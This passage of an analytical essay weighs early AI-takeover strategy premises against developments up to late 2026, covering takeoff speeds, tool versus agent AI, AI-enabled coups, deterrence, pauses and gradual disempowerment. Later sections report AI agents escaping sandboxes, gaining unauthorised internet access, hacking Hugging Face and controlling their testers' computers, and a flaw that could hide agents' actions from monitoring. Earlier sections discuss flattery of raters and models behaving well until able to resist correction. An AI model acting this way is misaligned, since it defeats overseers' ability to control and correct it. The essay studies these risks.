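These premises can now be compared with capable AI systems. The comparison can make them more or less plausible, but it can't settle them, because the premises are mainly about machines far more intelligent than people.

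### Insight or resources?

In 2001 Yudkowsky dropped his plan for a worldwide AI industry in favor of a small team, because he thought he had found the right theory of intelligence. The Singularity Institute could hardly have competed any other way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave its 2009 budget as $541,080 in his long 2012 criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Developers now spend hundreds of times as much to train a single leading AI system.

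Insight and resources can be compared using "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* treat this product as what determines how capable an AI is. If a small team discovers an algorithm that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power, the team can match a rival with ten times as many computers. A rival with a thousand times as many still has a hundred times the team's effective compute, and a thousand times if the discovery leaks and the rival uses it too.

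In this framework, resources and insight also increase each other. A better AI can do more kinds of work, so it attracts more investment, and it can help design cheaper computers. Both effects favour a project that already has a product to sell.

Philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives a more general reason to doubt that a few insights are enough. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but they had to put in vastly more money and labour because their research became eighteen times less productive.

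Insight has still mattered a great deal. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A small group had made roughly the kind of discovery Yudkowsky hoped for. But they published it, and the companies that gained most were those that could afford to train very large versions.

Hanson and Lenat's view that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge also looks largely right, since language models learn from a vast quantity of text. Lenat's team entered Cyc's knowledge by hand, but language models acquire theirs through a general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

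### Sudden progress inside one project

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff and proposes a way to test it. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. This is slow only by the standards of the debate, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

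Christiano's main argument is that a crude version of an invention is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will usually build it first. If a crude general AI is nearly as useful as a better one, it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one arrives. No project would then be in the position Yudkowsky imagined, with the only powerful AI in an otherwise ordinary world. Christiano thought most past technologies supported this argument and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

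He thought the best argument on the other side was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had also used. It suggests that a crude AI might be nearly useless. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, while developers will try to make even their early systems useful. An AI will also improve itself before it is very good at it, just more slowly.

Recent AI systems fit this part of Christiano's account well. Huge numbers of people have found language models useful even though the models made elementary mistakes. This is some evidence against a jump from useless to all-powerful, but a jump could still start from a system that is already useful.

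Christiano's test may also miss the most important changes. If AI quickly transforms research or hacking while factories and hospitals change slowly, a project might become dangerous before economic growth speeds up much.

He was never certain of a slow takeoff, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-third chance. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently also his, raises the figure from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of this is for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and the commenter puts the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%.

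Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden can matter less than it seems, because even gradual progress can leave people little time to set up new institutions. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year, without any single step being very large.

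Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. He thought a thirty-year lead might have been enough for world domination during the industrial revolution. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in this argument, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose research produces 100 useful ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to catch up. If research speeds up tenfold, they need less than four months. The lead needed for domination may have shrunk from thirty years to three, but the company's actual lead has shrunk by the same factor, so it is no closer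 to dominating the world.

To keep its three-year lead, the company would have to accumulate 3,000 secret ideas. That might be possible if it made most of the progress itself. But if nine-tenths of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would get those too. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

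He did think a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. Spying and leaks might also speed up less than research, making it easier to keep ideas secret long enough to use them. But his argument now depended on one company doing an unusually large share of the work.

So far, several companies have held the lead in turn, and their rivals have often matched a leading model within months. This counts against the idea that the first project to build a very capable AI must stay ahead, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a very fast takeoff.

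### Would the improvement happen in one machine?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, who also wrote *Engines of Creation*, disputed a different part of the premise. He argued that rapid improvement doesn't need an AI that rewrites itself. Developers can automate their work bit by bit, with one program that writes code, another that tests designs and others that produce training data. The research system then improves faster and faster, although no program in it changes its own design.

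Four years later, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* compared these predictions with the new large language models (LLMs). Drexler noted that developers were already using LLMs to generate training data for other models and to provide some of the training feedback. This is a self-improvement loop, but companies run it and people choose what to build next.

If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion is possible without a seed AI. A group that wanted to start an explosion would need a large research organisation more than a brilliantly designed program. But the many programs doing the work could still belong to one company, which might automate its research much sooner than its competitors and keep the benefits to itself.

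It's hard to tell from the amount of research AI does whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress. If a new generation of AI triples the effort that goes into research while the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress becomes 50% faster. If it doubles the effort and the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress becomes a third slower. AI does a growing share of the work in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how much the systems improve for each unit of effort, which Yudkowsky couldn't do in 2013.

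### An agent, a tool or a collection of services

Yudkowsky and Bostrom usually assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. CEV makes sense mainly for an agent. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had not argued for this assumption.

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one but doesn't drive the car. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always choose to build the tool.

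Such a tool might also help people work out how to build a safe agent later. It could even help improve itself, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Karnofsky therefore thought the institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build Friendly agents. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, replied that each of Karnofsky's objections was either correct or one the institute hadn't answered clearly in writing. He put the objection about tool AI in the second group.

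Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a tool which only explains its plans is less simple than it sounds, because it has to predict what the user will understand and then choose among possible explanations. In an example he took from a reader, a sick person asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain, and the patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

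He also pointed out that people may be unable to check a tool's advice. It might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell from the sequence how the protein would fold. Even so, a laboratory can sometimes test an answer that nobody understands. Researchers can make the protein, examine its shape and try it on cells before giving it to a patient. A plan for reforming a government is much harder to test this way.

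Karnofsky had expected AI to be a tool because most software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky's best reply was that people choose to build software that acts without human approval when getting approval is more trouble than it is worth. He said that people mainly notice the software they interact with directly. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, factory robots move without an operator's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one.

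Developers have since done much as Karnofsky expected. Many language models began as tools that wrote text for a person to read, and developers then connected them to web browsers, email and programs that run code. This took far less work than building the models. So he was right that the two steps can be separated, but this also makes it easy to turn a safe tool into an agent.

Drexler allowed for agents but didn't think the most capable AI had to be one. He expected a wide range of AI services, including services that develop new services, with agents as one kind of product. A translation program can draw on broad knowledge of the world without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given. He thought that by the time anyone built a powerful self-modifying agent, the world would already have other systems of similar ability that might help control it.

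He revised part of this in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems doing specialised jobs, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. General agents might therefore be easier to build than he had thought, and he now thought people would probably build them. He still saw no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful than a well-organised set of more limited ones.

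### Nobody writes the goal

Yudkowsky's early designs had explicit goals written by programmers, although the AI was supposed to treat them as hypotheses. Developers don't write a language model's goals this way. They first train it to predict text. In a common next stage, people or other AI systems rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Drexler stresses that the rating determines how the training program changes the model, and that the model isn't necessarily trying to get a good rating. Similarly, breeding dogs for gentleness doesn't give them the goal of winning prizes from breeders. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what the finished model tends to pursue. A model might be helpful in one conversation and play a villain in another, depending on what the user asks for.

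This weakens the picture of an AI that works steadily towards one fixed goal. But a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate ruthless planners, and Drexler thought such models could readily try to carry out the worst behaviour they can portray. A system can do harm during a single task even if it has no lasting goal of gaining power.

Training has also changed the problem CEV was meant to solve. Models now contain a broad picture of what people approve of, without anyone having had to write it down. Drexler thought an AI that was at least trying to serve people could use this picture to rule out, for instance, forcing brain surgery on everyone to make them happy. It seems less likely than it did in 2004 that an AI would fill the solar system with smiling faces, as in Yudkowsky's example, out of ignorance of what people want.

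But a machine may know what people want without acting on it. Training that rewards answers that please the raters can produce a model that cares about their welfare or one that is good at flattering them, and the two may behave identically in every test. Yudkowsky recognized in 2001 that an AI's goal could become a proxy for its programmers' signals. That worry fits modern training better than his hope of specifying exactly what those signals refer to.

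### One launch and no second attempt

Yudkowsky wanted the theory of Friendliness to be ready before the takeoff began. Karnofsky accepted this picture for the sake of argument and used it to criticize the institute. He thought that even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the safety of the institute's AI and found nothing wrong, the chance of disaster would still be above 90%.

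He admitted he had no tight argument for this number. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where experts still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Even a correct proof about an AI could use the wrong definition of safety. The AI could also have mistaken beliefs about the world that nobody noticed until the AI had begun to change things.

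If Karnofsky was even roughly right, the premise is a better reason to avoid any irreversible launch than to build a Friendly AI quickly. He preferred to start with tools and hand over decisions one at a time. For example, people could approve every request the AI made to collect new data, then drop this check for the kinds of request that had always turned out well.

Developers now rely more on trial and error than Yudkowsky's private team would have. They test a model, release it to a limited group, study what goes wrong and train a better version. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers but not one that other people have downloaded, so some releases are irreversible even when the model isn't very powerful. The early writers gave little thought to this long period of trial and error because they expected AI to pass through it quickly.

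Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can reply that practice with weak systems doesn't remove the final step, when an AI first becomes able to defeat any attempt to correct it. Every earlier test was on a system that couldn't do this, so those tests can't show directly how the new one will behave. A system that understood its situation might also behave well only until it was strong enough to resist correction.

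Both sides can be partly right. Suppose years of gradual deployment reduce the chance of a fatal flaw in the final system from 50% to 10%. The practice is very valuable, but a 10% chance of irreversible disaster remains. If ten projects each take that risk independently, and nobody can stop a flawed AI, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65%.

The reply assumes a sharp point after which correction fails. If power grows slowly and other capable systems can help contain the one that goes wrong, there may be several chances to recover. So the premise of a single launch depends heavily on the premise that one project pulls far ahead.

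### From intelligence to power

Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence. Defenders of the singularity expect a long period of accelerating growth to follow, ending with machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad denied that there was good evidence for this. Their claim is very strong, since even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

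Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad thought AI progress would slow down for several reasons besides the difficulty of finding new ideas. One slow step can hold up a whole process. If programmers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster, however fast that part gets. An AI that needs better computers has to wait for mines, factories and power stations. It also runs into physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

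He added that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has led to only roughly linear improvement in performance. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because player ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score ten times as large, so steady growth in the rating is exponential growth in that ratio.

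Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom is stronger. Chalmers supported the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad accepted some of Bostrom's examples, such as an AI that improves by reading a large library, but replied that a few quick gains don't show that the gains will continue.

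Defenders can answer that diminishing returns needn't stop an explosion if AI supplies enough extra researchers. Research on chips became eighteen times less productive over 43 years, and the industry compensated by hiring more people and spending more. A company with a program as good as its best engineers could offset the same decline as soon as it had the computers to run eighteen copies for each engineer, which would be much faster than training people.

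They can also give up the claim that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. If that much progress is enough for a decisive advantage, his argument against the singularity leaves much of Bostrom's strategy intact. Christiano, who was skeptical of sudden takeoffs, thought that even a crude general AI would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. He doubted only that the rest of the world would still be as it was in 2018 when such an AI arrived.

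Greater intelligence doesn't always bring the ability to control or remove an opponent. Karnofsky pointed out that humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have mostly failed. The example supports the point, though the comparison has limits. Mosquitoes survive partly by breeding in enormous numbers, which people can't do, and humans have wiped out many other species without even trying.

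How much these bottlenecks would hinder an AI depends on what it is trying to do. Nearly all the bottlenecks on Thorstad's list apply to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story. They limit breaking into computers much less, because an attack can spread as quickly as the network allows and AI systems can already find and exploit flaws in real software. Persuading people takes longer, but it doesn't require a factory. An AI might therefore gain power over computers and people long before it could build its own machines, while still needing humans to run the power stations.

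A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* proposed an upper limit on how much power an AI would need to take over the world. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably do so by ordinary military force, without any new weapon or special talent for persuasion. The commenter also wanted a lower limit but had only a rough idea of how to find one, based on the observation that people have come fairly close to ruling the world by persuasion but none has done it.

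## Unstated premises about builders, states and control

The early strategists also assumed that well-meaning builders could get ahead of everyone else, that governments would stay out or notice too late, that nobody could stop the technology, and that the main danger was a single takeover. A plan could fail if any of these assumptions was wrong, even if its account of the machines was correct.

### Well-meaning and ahead

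CEV and Bostrom's common good principle would both have stopped the first builders from favouring themselves, but only if those builders kept their word. OpenAI's founders tried to solve this problem in practice. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, published through a court case and on the company's website. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, which would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

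OpenAI's founders worried mainly about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk complained in 2016 of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI first planned to spread AI widely, so that many systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But in January 2016 co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the group should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He warned that otherwise someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might use its published work to start a hard takeoff, and Musk agreed.

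Control became an urgent question because of the money involved. By July 2017 Sutskever thought that a general AI might need up to $10 billion of hardware, and whoever raised that much could set terms. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that September in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a new company. He expected this to change quickly, with his share of the votes falling to 25% on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, replied that the structure still gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also admitted that they had nearly accepted his terms because they were thinking about their own shares, and asked Altman whether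 AI was truly his main motivation.

Musk left in 2018, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He also sued, and in May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had brought them too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury never considered the allegations themselves, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the founders kept their promises. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish in its defense. Still, these founders all said they feared an AI dictatorship, and within two years they couldn't agree on which of them to trust with the company.

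Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain why trust matters more in AI than in other industries. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems better than the top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could replace them. *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. A leader might use AI systems that obey only him, secretly make other systems loyal to himself, or keep the most capable ones for his own use. The paper recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to AI systems for several independent parties.

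Bostrom saw fear of their own colleagues as one of the restraints on human conspirators. A person with enough obedient AI systems would also lack that restraint. A LessWrong reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A human coup might therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power.

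Someone who accepts all this can still give Altman's answer, that somebody will be first anyway. The strength of that answer depends on how much the newcomer changes the risk. In an invented example, any existing project carries a 40% risk of disaster if it wins, while a careful newcomer carries a 20% risk and has a one in four chance of winning. If the newcomer joins, the total risk falls from 40% to 35%. But if the extra competition raises every project's risk by more than a seventh, joining makes disaster more likely overall. The 2013 race model suggests that adding a competitor usually increases the risk. Distrust of the leaders has twice added a competitor, since OpenAI began as a check on Google and xAI as a rival to OpenAI.

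In November 2026 the same question divided people who agree about the danger. Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which careful companies stop and their employees resign even if competitors carry on. He wants a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen, and he thinks that without one, people will need careful companies in the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign and raise the alarm have a real effect. Alexander's argument works only if a company can stay careful while it races, and OpenAI's early letters are a reason to doubt that good intentions are enough to keep it careful.

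### Would governments stay out?

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wanted politicians to leave him alone, and he hoped that companies selling supercomputer time would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when he ran the final program. He thought the United States was unlikely to impose a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unless the singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as disclosure rules and bans on government funding.

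By 2014, Bostrom expected states to be much more involved. OpenAI's founders expected this too. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally "Government project (when: ??)".

No government had taken over a leading AI company by the end of 2026, but governments were paying attention to these companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers. On 29 September the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

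The United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks, which Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. Both governments announced a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also claimed Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military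 decisions made with AI. No written statement from their meeting includes this agreement.

Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would ignore the subject, and they clearly haven't. It's harder to tell whether they would notice the decisive moment in time. A hotline helps only after somebody has recognised an incident, and companies usually find out first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. Regulators could still act after a delay like this if AI kept improving slowly, but a takeoff lasting weeks would be over before they learned of it.

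Governments may also notice and decide to do little. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also thinks people have to watch it carefully. A government that wants its companies to win may give them contracts and protection, which would help a leading project.

### Would rivals let one project win?

If one country is about to build an AI far more powerful than anyone else's, its rivals have a reason to stop the project whether or not the country can control the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it would leave the rivals at that country's mercy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

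A rival would begin by spying. It might then secretly sabotage the training so that the finished AI performed poorly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or nearby power stations. Its last resorts would be to bomb the data centre or threaten something else its opponent valued. Burying a data centre underground might protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project might cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would also remain a threat.

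If this is right, a decisive strategic advantage is hard to get because it is worth so much. Bostrom had thought such attacks possible, but Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on them and expect them to deter anyone from seeking a monopoly. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would provoke China, and a voluntary moratorium because armies want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt.

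Past cases give the argument mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and delayed its nuclear programme but didn't end it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, because it would slow both sides, but also as one that could lead to war and probably couldn't hold back AI permanently. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

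It may also be hard to tell when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They give the example of a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. A company might start this in the data centres it already uses for its customers, so satellites would see no new construction. If the copies made progress ten times faster overall, and a rival took six months to find out and agree on an attack, the AI would by then have advanced as much as it would have in five years at the old pace. Deterrence therefore works much better against a slow, visible project than against the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected.

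### Can anyone stop development?

Vinge and Bostrom both doubted that anyone could prevent a technology as valuable as AI, and Altman repeated this common view when he wrote to Musk in 2015. The institute that Yudkowsky co-founded no longer accepts it and wants governments to keep everybody from building a superintelligence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) make the institute's case. They argue that AI won't stop improving at human level, and that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones, which would be lethal. They also argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still prevent the catastrophe.

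Yudkowsky's readers in 2008 would have known most of this, though he still preferred a project of his own to world politics then. The institute evidently now thinks that changing politics, however hard, is more likely to work than building a safe superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its president, Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI while researchers keep developing specialised systems for cancer research and safer self-driving cars. This is a form of differential technological development, with a halt instead of a delay.

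A halt also looks more feasible than it did when people thought a small group with a brilliant idea might be enough to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to uranium, because governments can track where they go. Leading systems need enormous numbers of these chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. But better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on computing power. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, the limit would have to be about a thousand times lower after ten years.

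In 2026 some companies showed they could at least pause training briefly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for coordination within the industry and between countries. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him.

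Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to escape their restricted environments and found new flaws for OpenAI to fix. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The day before, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had described further weaknesses they found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

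These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But each company chose when to stop and restart, and none had to give up its competitive position for long, so the pauses are poor evidence that an international halt would last.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, doubt there will be a treaty. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris argues that the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody can yet reliably check whether China has stopped. The brothers instead expect Trump and Xi to make an emergency agreement after an AI causes a disaster that kills many people. Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if humanity can survive the first one, and Bostrom had warned in 2002 that it might not.

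Christiano, who had long argued that AI takeoff would be gradual, also wants to slow down now. In lectures from November 2026, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. Slowing down would give people time to develop the security and governance they need to slow down more later. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called in Congress for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, while the president promised not to stifle it.

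Nobody has shown that the world can stop AI, but the old claim that it can't was mostly a prediction about what governments and companies would choose. It also matters how long a halt has to last. If people used a twenty-year halt to learn how to control a superintelligence, they would only be making sure that the control methods arrived before the superintelligence, as Bostrom wanted.

### Losing control without a takeover

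The early plans focused on the moment when one project or machine became too powerful for anyone to resist. Bostrom's worry about slow evolution among competing minds influenced them much less, because he expected a good singleton to prevent that evolution.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has a job too.

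If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would lose their income and the power to strike. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence its laws. People would also have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to replace, which would make workers even easier to replace. Making each AI do what its owner wanted wouldn't be enough, because the owners would be under the same competitive pressure.

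This could happen even as people got richer. If human incomes grew by 3% a year and the whole economy by 10%, people would be about 2.4 times as rich after thirty years, but their share of the economy would have fallen by 86%. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In "absolute" disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and other scarce resources until people can't afford basic necessities.

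One weak point is that people would have many years to notice, and could tax the AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power also shapes politics and culture, so the means of resistance would weaken together. That is plausible, but the speed matters a lot, and they don't have a measured case of a society that no longer needs human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their power. Mass unemployment might, for example, cause a political crisis that stopped companies from building data centres.

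Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar "erosion of control". People hand over decisions because each step saves time or money, until nobody can switch the systems off without ruining the economy. Armies would have to rely on AI because an army without it would lose. Their own strategy, deterrence, may prevent any country from winning outright, but countries would go on competing, and that competition drives the erosion. Preventing a singleton could therefore leave the world exposed to the danger that Bostrom had proposed a singleton to address.

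A sudden takeover also remains possible, though it might involve more than one machine. Christiano worries about large numbers of AI agents acting together. He compares such a takeover attempt to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and ended up controlling the computers that were testing them. According to him, the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

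People might also give up control on purpose. Yudkowsky's Transition Guide of 2001 was meant to receive control from its makers, and by late 2026 critics called such plans "handoverism". Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz agrees but thinks the AI companies have no better plan, and that the only alternative at least as promising is not to build superintelligence. He also discusses the AI researcher Boaz Barak, who thinks people could keep control by using trusted AI systems to monitor and outmatch the others, but doesn't expect this to succeed on the present path.
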